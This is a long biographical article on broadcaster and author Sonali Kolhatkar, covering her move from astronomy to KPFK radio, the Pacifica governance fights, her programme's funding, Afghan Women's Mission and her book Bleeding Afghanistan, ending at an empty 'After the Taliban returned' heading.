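# Sonali Kolhatkar: from astronomy to progressive radio, books and columns

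## From astronomy to a radio job at KPFK, 1990s to 2002

Sonali Kolhatkar is a broadcaster, author and columnist in Pasadena, California. She hosts and produces *Rising Up With Sonali*, a weekly programme that airs on Free Speech TV, a progressive television network, and on radio stations owned by or affiliated with the Pacifica Foundation, a non-profit broadcaster. She has written three books and co-written another, and she is a writing fellow at Economy for All, a project of the non-profit Independent Media Institute.

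Kolhatkar's first profession was astronomy. She writes on her website that people ask her about this more than anything else, and she told the story in a 2014 TEDx talk and retold it in later interviews. Nearly everything on record about her life before 2002 comes from her, either directly or through journalists who interviewed her. The outline is consistent, but some details are not, and university and observatory documents help settle a few of them.

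### Texas and Hawaii

Kolhatkar grew up in Dubai in a family from India. She moved to the United States to study when she was 16, in about 1991 judging by her age in later biographies. "Coming to the U.S. was a dream of mine," she said in *Find Meaning in Your Work & Life*, a 2021 profile by the women's leadership organisation Take The Lead. She graduated from the University of Texas at Austin in 1996 with a double major in physics and astronomy.

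Kolhatkar then earned a master's degree at the University of Hawaii at Manoa. She calls it a master's in astronomy, as does her publisher's author biography, City Lights' *Sonali Kolhatkar*, while Take The Lead says "astrophysics". The difference matters little because the two words overlap in ordinary use, but astronomy is almost certainly correct. *College of Natural Sciences*, in the university's 2019–20 catalogue, lists the master's and doctorate under astronomy and uses "astrophysics" only for a bachelor's degree. The catalogue dates from about two decades after her degree, so it supports her version but doesn't prove it.

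It is unclear whether she did original research in Hawaii, as her biographies mention no thesis or scientific papers. Her degree does not imply a thesis either. Under the current rules in the University of Hawaii Institute for Astronomy's *MS in Astronomy*, students can choose a "Plan A" degree with a thesis or a "Plan B" degree without one.

### Software for a telescope still on the ground

From 1998 to 2002 Kolhatkar worked as a software developer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena. She says she wrote software for one of NASA's space telescopes, and the biography in KRDI-LP's *Uprising Radio with Sonali*, a small radio station's page for her first programme, calls her a "software engineer". Take The Lead describes her as "on faculty as an Applications Developer". Although "faculty" means professors, an applications developer is a programmer, and there is no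 good reason to call her a former Caltech professor.

Kolhatkar does not name the telescope on her website, but Rebecca Waer (2014), in the Pasadena Weekly cover story *Invitation to an 'Uprising'*, places her at Caltech's Spitzer Science Center, the base for science operations of the Spitzer Space Telescope. Waer dates the job to the early 1990s, which cannot be right, since Kolhatkar was then a teenager newly arrived in the country or an undergraduate in Texas. The error makes Waer's account less reliable on this point, though the centre fits the later dates well.

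Spitzer was an observatory for infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Throughout Kolhatkar's time at Caltech, it had not yet launched and was called the Space Infrared Telescope Facility (SIRTF). NASA launched it in August 2003 (Astronomy, 2020) and renamed it after the physicist Lyman Spitzer Jr. It operated until January 2020.

NASA meant SIRTF to serve scientists everywhere, so the centre needed a great deal of software to take their requests for observing time and turn the successful ones into instructions for the spacecraft. Green's *SIRTF science operations system* described the centre as it finished building and testing this system before launch. The system handled the submission of proposals, long-range planning and short-term scheduling.

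An astronomer would download a planning tool written in Java and fill in a template for the kind of observation they wanted. The tool contacted servers at Caltech, which estimated how long the exposure would take, how much background glow would interfere and when the target would be in view. Once the centre had accepted a proposal, the same server software worked out the sequence of commands for the instruments. The centre planned to release the first version of the tool to astronomers in spring 2000, about halfway through Kolhatkar's stay.

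Neither Kolhatkar nor her interviewers specify which part of this she wrote. If Waer has the right centre, Kolhatkar did engineering work to prepare for a mission and left more than a year before the telescope took its first picture, so the phrase "worked on a NASA space telescope" can easily give the wrong impression.

### Why she left

Kolhatkar told Take The Lead that she had a great job at Caltech but that the work "did not feel meaningful". She had also become disillusioned with science, which she called "fairly patriarchal". She said the field had changed a lot in the twenty or so years since, with many more women in it, but was still not perfect. Her TEDx talk is also about the search for meaning, and its title, as Take The Lead gives it, ends with "How I Found Meaning in My Life".

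The lack of meaning is the better supported of the two reasons. It recurs in the talk's title and the interview, and it matches what she was doing in her spare time. Her complaint about patriarchy in the interview is general and cites no incident. It is absent from Waer's 2014 profile, in which Kolhatkar speaks of science with some warmth. Waer also reports her view that white men dominated the American news media, so she did not think her new profession was any better in this respect. She gave both explanations more than a decade after she changed careers, when she had already told the story often.

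Waer says that Kolhatkar learned about the situation of Afghan women under the Taliban while at Caltech, and gave up a lucrative career to found a non-profit, Afghan Women's Mission, to support them. The motive is plausible, but the order of events is wrong. Kolhatkar co-founded the organisation in 2000 and stayed at Caltech until 2002. According to KRDI-LP's biography, she had "long been an activist on the side", speaking about women's rights and American policy in Afghanistan. For about two years, she wrote software for a living and campaigned outside work. The break was less sudden than the phrase "from astrophysicist to radio host" suggests, since she continued her activism after leaving Caltech and then found paid work much closer to it.

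Kolhatkar was drawn to KPFK in particular, not to journalism in general. She told Waer, "Had there not been a KPFK, I wouldn't be a journalist today." She said she had found "an unfiltered voice to the world" nowhere else on the dial and probably would not have walked through the door of any other station.

### Pacifica, KPFK and the listeners' money

The Pacifica Foundation owns KPFK, which broadcasts in Los Angeles at 90.7 FM. The pacifist Lewis Hill and several colleagues set up the foundation in California in 1946 because they wanted a station funded by listeners rather than advertisers, who could be expected to avoid controversy. The first Pacifica station, KPFA in Berkeley, went on the air in 1949, and KPFK followed in 1959. Pacifica later acquired stations in New York, Houston and Washington. It also supplies programmes to dozens of affiliated independent stations, which can get them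 through an online exchange called Audioport.

Anyone with a radio can hear KPFK free, and several times a year the presenters interrupt the schedule to ask for pledges. Most listeners never give, so the station depends on a committed minority. On KPFK's page for Kolhatkar's current programme, *Rising Up w/ Sonali*, an appeal to "Pledge Now!" appears directly above the station's description of itself as a "progressive media outlet challenging corporate media perspectives". On a later page, *Rising Up with Sonali*, the station describes the programme as funded entirely by listeners, and Kolhatkar's own website asks for subscriptions and one-off donations. Around 2000 the Pacifica stations also received grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television.

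This arrangement frees a station from advertisers, but it raises an awkward question about ownership. Listeners paid most of the bills, but the foundation held the broadcasting licences and its national board appointed the management. Donors had no vote, and their only influence was through the advisory boards at each station, which sent members to the national board.

In February 1999 the national board closed that route and gave itself the power to choose its own members. Its practical argument was that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting objected to people sitting on a station's advisory board and the governing board at once, which put Pacifica's federal grants at risk. Supporters of the leadership also thought that the network's audience was small for such powerful transmitters, and that it needed more professional programmes and less local improvisation. Opponents replied that a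 board which picked its own successors would be accountable to nobody. They feared that it would moderate the stations' politics or even sell a station, since the Berkeley and New York frequencies were worth a great deal to a commercial buyer. That fear became hard to dismiss in the summer of 1999, when a media activist group received by mistake an email in which a board member discussed such a sale.

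By then the dispute had become public in Berkeley. Pacifica had declined to renew the contract of KPFA's manager, Nicole Sawaya, and had dismissed the veteran presenter Larry Bensky for criticising the decision on air. In July it shut the staff out of the building and ran the station without them for about three weeks, while thousands of people marched in protest. A similar struggle began at WBAI, the New York station, in December 2000, when management changed the locks and dismissed staff. Listeners, advisory board members and dissenting directors went to court. Campaigners also urged donors to withhold their money, the only leverage the funding model gave them.

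The sides settled in December 2001. An interim board took over to write new rules, which Pacifica adopted in 2003. Under these rules, people who gave a small sum or volunteered a few hours became voting members. Members and staff at each station elected a local station board, and the local boards chose most of the national directors. KPFK invited its members to nominate candidates and vote in Pacifica's 2026 board elections.

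Kolhatkar sided with the protesters. The only evidence of her part is a clause in KRDI-LP's biography, which describes her as a KPFK listener who "took part in the activities of listeners to reclaim the Pacifica network". The text ends with a pointer to her programme's website and probably originated there, so this is probably her own account, and "reclaim" is the protesters' word. It doesn't specify whether she organised anything or only turned up. She later served as a staff representative on KPFK's local station board and, in 2004, as a staff director on the national board. Both were elected posts of the kind the new rules had created, and she held one within about two years of joining the station.

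### The tryout of March 2002

Waer reports that a friend suggested she look for a job at KPFK. In March 2002, at age 27, she tried out as host and producer of the station's *Morning Show*, a two-hour daily public affairs programme, and got the job.

She had never worked in broadcasting. When Take The Lead asked about earlier journalism, she mentioned only "writing for a kids’ magazine when I was a pre-teen". But according to Waer, her work for Afghan Women's Mission had already led to writing, speaking engagements around the country and media interviews. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the American invasion of Afghanistan that October, a public affairs programme in Los Angeles badly needed someone who could talk fluently about that country. Her ability to discuss Afghanistan may have counted for more at the audition than her years in science, though neither profile quotes anyone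 who was there.

The timing of the tryout may also have helped. It came about three months after the settlement, when Pacifica had new national leadership drawn partly from the movement she had supported. Her biographies do not link the two events, and the dates alone cannot show that one led to the other.

Kolhatkar gives science some of the credit for her work in journalism. "The methods of research helped," she told Take The Lead. Seven years earlier, she had told Waer: "Science is about trying to understand how things work. That’s journalism, too". She said journalism uncovers why things are the way they are and where they came from, and she thought her background in the hard sciences, especially cosmology, had prepared her for it. The comparison fits the habit of asking about causes better than it fits method, because an astronomer can usually check a result against new observations,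 while the host of a daily programme has to judge by the next morning whether a guest is reliable. Kolhatkar had hosted a daily morning programme for about sixteen months before she launched her own, *Uprising*, in July 2003.

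## How the programme works, from Uprising to Rising Up With Sonali

*Uprising* aired on KPFK from 8 to 9 a.m. every weekday, when much of Los Angeles is driving to work. KRDI-LP's biography and Waer's profile date its launch to July 2003, while the farewell note on the programme's website, *End of an Era… And a New Beginning* (2016), gives August. All three dates probably came from Kolhatkar or her staff. A former co-producer, looking back in OC Weekly, called it the station's flagship show in 2005.

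Kolhatkar also sat on KPFK's local board and Pacifica's national board in these years, though KRDI-LP's biography is the only source for this. Under the new rules, listeners held three-quarters of the seats on a local board and paid staff shared the rest with volunteers, so listeners could always outvote staff. She later blamed this system for much of what went wrong at KPFK.

### Berkeley and television, 2014

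By 2014 Kolhatkar had co-hosted *Up Front*, a 7 a.m. programme on KPFA, for two years. That May KPFA added *Uprising* at 8 a.m. The station's announcement, which Uprising (2014) republished, quoted the interim manager of both stations on the "spectacular results" of a trial week during a pledge drive.

To make room, KPFA dropped the *Morning Mix*, a set of local programmes with rotating hosts. About 100 people came to the station on 26 May, and the displaced hosts went on the air in place of *Uprising*. The San Francisco Labor Council complained that the new programme came from Los Angeles and didn't cover the Bay Area. Supporters of the change claimed more than $11,000 an hour in pledges for the trial week, but Pacifica in Exile's *“The” Uprising at KPFA* (2014), a newsletter hostile to the foundation's leadership, put *Uprising*'s average at KPFK that month at $2,051 an hour. Both figures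 could be right, since a special appeal for a new show may raise far more than a routine drive, but the lower one is the better guide to what the programme normally earned.

To add a television version, Kolhatkar and her producer, Bipasha Shom, set out to raise $60,000 in 30 days on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. They raised about $62,500, by Waer's count. Half was to pay one technician who knew studio equipment well. The rest went towards cameras, lights, sound engineers and a mixer for "live-to-tape" recording, in which a programme is recorded straight through, as if live, and needs little editing. KPFK's chief engineer adapted a radio studio for the cameras. The television version debuted on Free Speech TV on 27 October 2014, according to Uprising (2014). Each programme aired live on radio in the morning and on television that afternoon. Among Pacifica programmes, only *Democracy Now!*,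 Amy Goodman's daily news hour, had done this before.

### The cuts of 2015

The arrangement lasted about ten months. In May 2015 Pacifica appointed Leslie Radford, a former board member who had taught public speaking at community colleges, as KPFK's general manager. According to Pacifica in Exile's *Uprising at KPFK* (2015), 57 staff members signed a letter opposing the appointment, and Kolhatkar pushed for and got a meeting about it. Relations were therefore bad before any cuts began.

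On 17 August Radford told the staff that their pay would fall by half for four months, starting in two weeks. She cited debts of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pacifica in Exile reported that SAG-AFTRA, the staff's union, told its members it had never agreed to this. Management then cut Kolhatkar's airtime to match her pay. According to a message she posted on Facebook, which Pacifica in Exile's *Lydia Brazon, Executive Director* reproduced, management told her it would need *Uprising* only "on a part-time basis weekly". In a letter in Uprising's *Archive for September, 2015* (2015), she announced that she would be off the air two or three days out of five and that volunteers would fill in.

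In LAist's *Progressive Radio Station KPFK Could Be On The Brink Of Collapse*, Radford answered that the station needed "a little time and a little space" to reorganise, and that "KPFK is coming back". Her supporters argued that an across-the-board cut, including managers, saved most of the jobs. They later credited it with turning a deficit of nearly half a million dollars into a narrow surplus, and welcomed the new voices in the morning schedule, including several Black women journalists.

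The debts explain the loss of pay better than the loss of airtime. In the *Letter of No Confidence in KPFK General Manager* (2015), staff wrote that *Uprising*'s team had offered to make five radio programmes a week on half-time pay once the television version ended. If so, the shorter schedule saved no wages. A manager might still hesitate to accept full-time work for half-time pay under a union contract, and Kolhatkar had complained of having to choose between working unpaid and going off the air.

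Free Speech TV pulled out during the dispute. Pacifica in Exile, citing Kolhatkar's blog, reported that Radford had asked the network to show a version with several hosts, and that the network had refused and ended the contract. The newsletter firmly opposed Radford, but it had also opposed *Uprising*'s move to Berkeley a year earlier, so it did not simply take Kolhatkar's side.

Kolhatkar took her case to a wider public in a 2015 Los Angeles Times op-ed, *KPFK's death by democracy*. She blamed the listener-dominated board for the debts and said too few people had voted in KPFK's latest election to reach a quorum. She described the listeners who had won the new rules as sincere but mistaken. She did not mention that she had supported their movement or sat on the boards it created, which readers would have wanted to know.

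Others shared her diagnosis, however. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that Pacifica had gone through 19 permanent or interim executive directors since 2003, and that critics still blamed low turnout for factional boards. Grace Aaron, a national director from KPFK, replied that the board had been "very functional".

While she was off KPFK's schedule, Kolhatkar put segments online labelled "Banned broadcast on KPFK" (Uprising, 2015). "Banned" was an exaggeration, since the station had cut her hours but had not objected to particular interviews. KPFA planned to keep carrying her five days a week.

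*Uprising* ended in March 2016 and *Rising Up With Sonali* replaced it, with Anna Buss as senior producer. Kolhatkar kept the 8 a.m. hour on KPFK, so the new name may have been the biggest change for regular listeners. The programme also returned to Free Speech TV as a daily show.

### From five days to one

The last daily edition went out on 2 April 2021. In a message to her audience, Kolhatkar called the work "tough, relentless", and too much for a crew of two, herself and Buss. She said she was taking a leave of absence from KPFK and would make a weekly version instead.

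By the summer the leave had become a resignation. KPFK was again short of money. Pacifica's *A tale of revival* (2021) put the station's 2020 deficit at $700,000 and described a 30% cut in expenses when it was close to missing payroll. Management also wanted to limit severance pay to four weeks, although long-serving staff had earned up to 26. Ali Lexa, a union negotiator and the station's web director, set out the staff's objections in *Stop the unfair attacks on workers at KPFK* (2021). They wanted existing employees to keep what they had earned, while Pacifica's management argued that its contract changes would make the network solvent.

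Kolhatkar and Buss left without severance, according to *Talks return! But the struggle continues* (Lexa, 2021), and Kolhatkar continued the weekly programme at KPFK as a volunteer. Overwork is the only reason she gave for ending the daily show, though the dispute is unlikely to have encouraged her to return to it.

### Making an edition

Kolhatkar now does every production job herself. She chooses the subjects, books the guests, researches the stories and writes the script, which she reads from a teleprompter she also operates. She runs the sound and video equipment during the recording, then edits and mixes the programme, uploads it and promotes it on social media. She estimates that other programmes would use four or five people for this.

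She had already been doing much of that work for years. An earlier biography at the Women's Media Center, from the first years of the weekly edition, credits her with all the research, writing and editing and with booking most of the guests. She has probably since taken over the remaining bookings and the technical work. KPFK's programme page still lists Buss as senior producer and technical director, but it also lists a partnership with a magazine that has closed, so it is likely out of date. Kolhatkar does have outside help with the website and graphics.

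The daily programme usually opened with a "Newsflash", in which a guest, often an academic, discussed the day's headlines. Separate interviews followed. On 15 September 2015, for example, the journalism professor Robert Jensen discussed the news, including the war in Syria. Kolhatkar then spoke to a lecturer in Melbourne about Australia's change of prime minister and to a Latino community leader about the police killing of a Mexican farmworker in Washington state. She also interviewed Eileen Pollack, one of the first two women to earn a physics degree at Yale, about why science was "still a boy's club".

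The weekly edition still runs for an hour. WPPM, a community station in Philadelphia, broadcast it on 6 March 2026 and logged music at 7:01, 7:24, 7:41 and 7:58 a.m. That leaves one block of about 23 minutes and two of about 17, long enough for a guest to explain something in detail.

Opponents of her guests' views rarely appear in the listings from autumn 2015. To discuss a court ruling against charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, she invited an editor of *Rethinking Schools* who had written against them. Her guest on a new Pacific trade agreement came from Friends of the Earth, which opposed it. When she covered a law requiring police to record the race of people they stopped, she noted in her introduction that officers were "up in arms", then interviewed a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. She also interviewed former insiders, such as a retired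 police lieutenant, but he was by then campaigning against drug prohibition. In this format, the host has to put the other side's case in her questions.

### Stations, viewers and subscribers

Pacifica's affiliates can get the radio version from Audioport for free, according to the programme's Rising Up With Sonali page. Each station picks its own slot. KPFK airs it on Tuesdays at 3 p.m. and KBOO in Portland, Oregon, on Fridays at 6 p.m. Kolhatkar says "dozens" of stations carry it, including ones in Denver, Tampa and Columbus. That is plausible, since Pacifica claimed 210 affiliates in 2021, but she has not published a full current list. Free Speech TV shows the television version on Thursdays by satellite and streaming, and there is also a podcast.

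Nobody has published an audience figure for the programme itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that KPFK as a whole had about 130,000 listeners in an average week in 2020, and as few as 1,000 in an average quarter-hour. Two other Los Angeles public stations had up to ten times that audience with much weaker signals. Pacifica in Exile put Free Speech TV's reach in 2015 at 40 million homes, but that figure counts households that could receive the channel, not those that watched it.

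Free distribution widens the audience but brings in no money. The daily show had raised its share of funds through KPFK's pledge drives. *YES!*, a non-profit magazine where Kolhatkar was an editor, sponsored the weekly show from September 2023. When *YES!* closed, she asked her audience to subscribe, from $4 a month, in Rising Up With Sonali's *YES! Media to Sunset, Rising Up Going Independent*. The announcement came about a year and a half after the *YES!* version began, so it probably dates from 2025. Kolhatkar's website gives June 2024 for the closure, probably a mistake for June 2025.

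Kolhatkar doesn't disclose how many subscribers she has, but a thousand people paying the minimum would bring in $48,000 a year before fees. That is less than many salaries in Los Angeles and would leave nothing for a producer. She says subscribers fund the programme entirely, but she also lists several freelance writing jobs when explaining how she makes a living, so her other work probably subsidises it.

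### Solutions journalism

The *YES!* sponsorship also changed the content. The magazine practised solutions journalism, which covers how people respond to a problem and how well the response works, as well as the problem itself. *Introducing YES! Presents*, the magazine's announcement, promised interviews with its writers and coverage of "justice-driven work", including reparations, abortion access and labour organising. *Uprising* had already interviewed many campaigners, so the guests may not have changed much. But on the daily programme Kolhatkar could ask them what had just gone wrong, while on the new one she was meant to ask what people were doing about it. She now bills the programme as an "antidote to the doom and gloom of mainstream news".

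Critics of solutions journalism often say that it slides into advocacy, because a reporter who sets out to find a solution has a reason to make it look good. Practitioners reply that proper method prevents this. The Solutions Journalism Network, an American organisation that trains reporters, asks them to explain how a response to a problem works, give evidence of its results and describe its limitations. A story that meets those conditions can conclude that a popular idea has failed.

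That good defence of the method only partly covers Kolhatkar's programme. Her site promises to lift up solutions that bring economic, racial, gender and environmental justice closer, so she has settled the goals before the reporting starts. People also disagree about whether reparations and police abolition are the right aims, and evidence that a campaign is winning support doesn't show that its opponents are wrong. An interview with a campaigner tests a policy's limits only if the host presses for them. Kolhatkar has never claimed to be neutral, and in her 2015 op-ed she wrote with approval that KPFK and Pacifica had "always embraced 'advocacy journalism'". The programme is best understood as advocacy, though some interviews may also meet the standards of solutions reporting.

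### Awards and a record

The Los Angeles Press Club named Kolhatkar Best TV Anchor in 2015, the year *Uprising* lost its television slot. The citation on her website describes her as "a no-nonsense journalist asking tough questions". She says the club also nominated her for Best Radio Anchor four years in a row; KPFA had put the number at three in a May 2014 announcement. In 2019 John Nichols of *The Nation* put her on his annual honour roll for Best Multimedia News, writing that she brought economic and racial justice into stories everyone else was covering, such as impeachment. *The Nation* shares her politics, so the press club's award is stronger evidence of her standing with other journalists.

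Kolhatkar also says that *Uprising* became the longest-running drive-time show on KPFK hosted by a woman. It lasted more than twelve and a half years, or nearly eighteen if its successor's daily run in the same hour counts. The claim is plausible for programmes made at KPFK, though only she and stations repeating her biography make it. The claim is doubtful if programmes made elsewhere count, because Goodman has hosted *Democracy Now!* since 1996 and Pacifica stations carry it in the morning. The 2016 farewell note extended the claim to all of Southern California but offered no comparison with the region's other stations.

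## Afghan Women's Mission and the book Bleeding Afghanistan

Kolhatkar learned how Afghan women lived under the Taliban from the website of the Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan (RAWA), which listed the regime's edicts against women's education, work and assembly. She dates this to 2000 in *Afghan Feminists Told Us War Wouldn’t Free Them* (2021), an essay for *YES!*, and says she then joined "a handful of other Americans" in starting a non-profit, Afghan Women's Mission, to pay for RAWA's projects. The organisation dates its first operations to January 2000, so either she began organising within weeks of reading the site or one of the dates is approximate. Waer's profile names no other founder, which gives her too much credit.

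A student activist known as Meena founded RAWA in Kabul in 1977 to campaign for women's rights and secular democracy. Assassins killed her in Pakistan ten years later. RAWA has opposed the Soviet occupation, the Islamist militias that fought it, the Taliban and the American invasion, so it has had few powerful allies. Its members work underground in Afghanistan and among refugees in Pakistan, usually under false names.

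In 2000 Kolhatkar organised an American speaking tour for two RAWA members. They showed a video of the Taliban executing a woman in Kabul's stadium, which another member had secretly filmed from under her burqa in 1999. American television showed the footage repeatedly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it probably helped build support for a war that RAWA opposed.

### Paying for a hospital and schools

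Afghan Women's Mission began with a plan to reopen Malalai Hospital in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, for Afghan refugees. It reopened the hospital in late 2001, and treatment was free. *Malalai Hospital Saves Life of 8 day old Afghan Girl* (Brodsky, 2003) describes a baby with a blood infection whose mother had needed two days to persuade the men of the family to let her go to hospital. In 2005 a clinic in the Khewa refugee camp replaced the hospital.

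The Americans at Afghan Women's Mission, all volunteers, raise the money for the projects, which RAWA runs. An undated list in the group's *Programs We Fund* includes eight schools in Pakistan's cities and refugee camps, with nearly 2,000 pupils. The group has also paid for orphanages, emergency relief and the repair of irrigation canals in Farah, a province in western Afghanistan.

In late 2002, RAWA began building Danish (Dari for "knowledge"), a girls' school in Farah with room for 150 pupils at a time. A donor family, the Billeses, paid for it every year from 2003 and later added a satellite internet connection. By 2017 their support had ended, and in *Danish School for Girls in Farah Province, Afghanistan* the group admitted that it had "fallen severely behind" with money for salaries and materials.

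The group also supports RAWA's political work, including demonstrations, and brings Afghan speakers to the United States. The best known is Malalai Joya, who won a seat in the Afghan parliament in 2005. Her colleagues banned her in 2007 after she denounced the warlords among them.

Afghan Women's Mission takes donations through a fiscal sponsor, a larger non-profit that makes them tax-deductible and handles the accounts for a fee. A sponsored project does not normally file its own tax return, so it is hard to work out how much the group has raised in total or sent to RAWA. In the 2006 newspaper profile *KPFK’s Sonali Kolhatkar and Caltech’s Jim Ingalls offer a new way*, Piasecki called the group RAWA's largest source of support but gave no sum.

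In December 2011 the International Humanities Center, which sponsored Afghan Women's Mission, told the group that its money was gone. This loss is the largest sum on record for the group. About 200 other small groups were in the same position. According to Gottlieb (2012), in *Nonprofits fear money in center’s care vanished*, a Los Angeles Times report, a consultant to the centre told the groups that the centre had spent their donations on legal fees, back taxes and offices costing $12,000 a month. The centre's director maintained that the money had gone only to the projects and to keeping the centre running.

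Afghan Women's Mission lost $404,000, more than any other group, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). Kolhatkar said donations had been about $10,000 a month before the collapse and had since slowed to "a trickle". The lost money equaled more than three years of donations at the earlier rate, so the group had probably received some large gifts or was holding a reserve. Afghan Women's Mission found a new sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, but warned in December 2012 that RAWA's projects might have to close.

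After the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, the group set aside new donations to send to displaced Afghans through RAWA. The last post on the Afghan Women's Mission website, from February 2022, promotes an appeal by Joya's supporters. The site still listed ways to give in 2026, but there is no public sign of new projects, events or reports in 2025 or 2026. The volunteers may still be sending money quietly, since RAWA has good reason to avoid publicity under the Taliban.

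### The argument of *Bleeding Afghanistan*

Kolhatkar wrote *Bleeding Afghanistan: Washington, Warlords, and the Propaganda of Silence* with James Ingalls, a Caltech astronomer and co-director of Afghan Women's Mission, while she was hosting *Uprising*. Seven Stories Press, a left-wing publisher in New York, released it in September 2006, and the proceeds went to RAWA. *Bleeding Afghanistan* argues that the United States helped create the conditions from which it later claimed to rescue Afghans.

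*Bleeding Afghanistan* begins its account with the Soviet occupation of the 1980s. The CIA sent billions of dollars through Pakistan to seven Islamist resistance groups, known together as the mujahideen. According to the book, Washington favoured the most violent commanders, above all Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, because they would kill the most Soviet troops. After the Soviet Union left and its client government fell, these factions fought each other for Kabul with American-supplied weapons. The book cites an estimate that attacks on the city killed 25,000 to 45,000 civilians between 1992 and early 1996. Many Afghans therefore welcomed the Taliban at first, hoping for some order.

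In 2001 the United States used many of the same warlords, by then called the Northern Alliance, to drive out the Taliban, and let them take government posts. An international peacekeeping force might have restrained them, but it had only about 5,000 troops and its mandate confined it to Kabul. Kolhatkar and Ingalls calculated that Afghanistan would have needed about 134,000 to match the ratio of peacekeepers to people in Bosnia. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, saw no point in spending "all the time and money and effort" on a wider force. Warlords' militias filled the gap in the countryside, and Kolhatkar and Ingalls argue that their abuses, together with American raids and bombing, made the Taliban acceptable again to many Afghans. They date NATO's takeover of the peacekeeping force to 2005, but it happened in August 2003.

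The book then turns to women's rights. American politicians and celebrities had made the burqa a symbol of Taliban cruelty, though many conservative Afghan women wore it both before and after Taliban rule. Kolhatkar and Ingalls argued that this picture of silent victims made an invasion look like a rescue and left out women who had been organising for decades. "Militant and vocal Afghan women are not as easy to 'liberate'," they wrote. They also noticed that American concern for Afghan women faded once the men abusing them were US allies.

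They use "propaganda of silence" to mean that news organisations can serve a government by not covering a subject, even if they publish nothing false. In their adaptation of the chapter for FAIR, a media watchdog, they counted articles about Afghanistan in an index of five major American newspapers. They found about 2,805 from the second half of the 1980s, when Soviet troops occupied the country, and 531 from 1990 to 1994, when American-armed factions were wrecking Kabul. The same papers ran about ten times as many articles on the war in Bosnia from 1990 to 1994, although by their figures more civilians died in Kabul than in Sarajevo over comparable periods.

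News coverage of Afghanistan peaked in October 2001, then fell back to its level before the September 11 attacks. Donations to Afghan Women's Mission, another measure of attention, rose and fell almost in step with the coverage.

Kolhatkar and Ingalls called for all foreign forces to withdraw, "but only after disarmament is complete", with the United Nations in charge and a peacekeeping force whose sole job would be to stop attacks on civilians. They also wanted the United States to pay reparations. Ingalls told Piasecki that these were a debt for the destruction the country had sponsored in the 1980s, not a humanitarian favour.

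### Evidence and reviews

*Bleeding Afghanistan* draws on declassified government documents, press and human rights reports, and interviews with Afghan activists, journalists, lawyers, refugees and students. Its authors travelled to Afghanistan in February 2005. Richard Alan Leach, reviewing the book for Toward Freedom, believed they had spent most of that year there. Piasecki's "several weeks" is far more likely, since Kolhatkar had a daily radio programme to present.

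They visited the RAWA school in Farah and an orphanage, and met war widows and Joya, who was not yet in parliament. RAWA probably introduced them to many of the people they met, so the interviews are good evidence of what secular activists thought but weaker evidence about Afghans in general. On the central question of peacekeepers, however, *Bleeding Afghanistan* could also cite a study by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, whose researchers had interviewed hundreds of Afghans and aid workers. All of them wanted the force to go beyond Kabul.

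Reviewers on the left were enthusiastic about the book. In a review for Peace News, *Sonali Kolhatkar and James Ingalls, 'Bleeding Afghanistan'*, Carlyle (2007) called it "probably the book for activists to read" and singled out the chapter on how Washington steered Afghan politics after 2001. But he thought disarmament under the UN looked as distant as ever. Leach was surprised that Kolhatkar and Ingalls did not simply want the troops sent home.

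In the Winnipeg Free Press, Stimpson (2006), in *'Propaganda of silence' ignores U.S. Afghan role*, praised the book's thorough research, with its 706 endnotes, but thought "propaganda" was the wrong word. He wrote that there was no conspiracy and that editors had "just moved on to other things".

The article counts cannot settle this, because an editor who thought only about American readers would also send reporters wherever American troops were. *Bleeding Afghanistan* has better evidence of pressure from John F. Burns of The New York Times, who wrote in 1990 that critics of the mujahideen "became targets" of American officials. One State Department official suggested that the Afghan government had duped him. That shows how officials treated a few reporters, but it doesn't explain why coverage fell by four-fifths. Kolhatkar and her co-author, James Ingalls, might answer that silence helps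 a government whatever the motive, but "neglect" would still have described most of their evidence more accurately.

### The 2009 dispute over troops

The Feminist Majority Foundation, an American women's organisation, had campaigned against the Taliban since the 1990s. In 2009, as President Barack Obama sent more soldiers to Afghanistan, it opposed an immediate withdrawal. Kolhatkar and Rawi (2009) accused it of lending feminist legitimacy to the war in *Why Is a Leading Feminist Organization Lending Its Name to Support Escalation*. Mariam Rawi was the pseudonym of a RAWA member.

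They argued that war was now a bigger problem for Afghan women than patriarchy. More than 2,000 civilians had died in 2008, and an air strike in Farah in May 2009 had killed an estimated 120 people. Parliament had 67 women, but most of them sided with the warlords. They wrote that, except for a small number of women in Kabul, Afghan women's lives had stayed the same or become much worse. They wanted a negotiated settlement and thought better living conditions would bring security, whereas the military expected to win first and rebuild later. They got at least one statistic wrong, giving mothers a 1 in 55 chance of surviving childbirth when that was roughly the risk of dying.

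Eleanor Smeal, the foundation's president, and Helen Cho, a board member, replied in *Why Is the FMF Refusing to Abandon the Women and Girls*. They wrote that they had not supported the bombing in 2001, and that the call to "expand peacekeeping forces" that Kolhatkar and Rawi had attacked came from an outdated 2002 fact sheet. The foundation had asked for peacekeepers then because women in Kabul told its representatives they wanted security above all.

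*Bleeding Afghanistan* had made the same case for peacekeepers and listed the Feminist Majority among its supporters. By 2009 the force was fighting a war under NATO, so Kolhatkar had good reason to oppose its expansion. But she and Rawi should have told readers that she had once wanted something similar.

Smeal and Cho also had evidence of progress. The Taliban had banned girls from school, but by 2008 girls made up more than a third of the about 6 million children attending. Women made up 49% of health workers. Much of the country was still too dangerous for aid organisations, and attackers had killed 36 aid workers in 2008. Smeal and Cho warned that if American forces left, the country "would likely fall under Taliban control".

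In *Statement by Sonali Kolhatkar, Co-Director of Afghan Women’s Mission*, Kolhatkar answered that the foundation had never opposed the Afghan war as it had the Iraq war, and that its silence amounted to tacit support. She agreed that Washington should stop backing warlords and spend more on development. That left one real disagreement, over whether soldiers made it possible to deliver aid or drew more violence to the places that needed it. Attacks on aid workers had risen while foreign troops were in the country, which fits either view.

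News & Letters' *Afghan women* (2009) pointed out that both sides said they were following Afghan women. Kolhatkar and Rawi quoted Joya, who wanted the occupation to end. Smeal and Cho relied on Sima Samar, the head of Afghanistan's human rights commission, who wanted security restored until Afghan forces could take over. The foundation also cited a poll in which only 4% of Afghans wanted the Taliban back, but people can fear the Taliban without wanting more American soldiers.

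### After the Taliban returned

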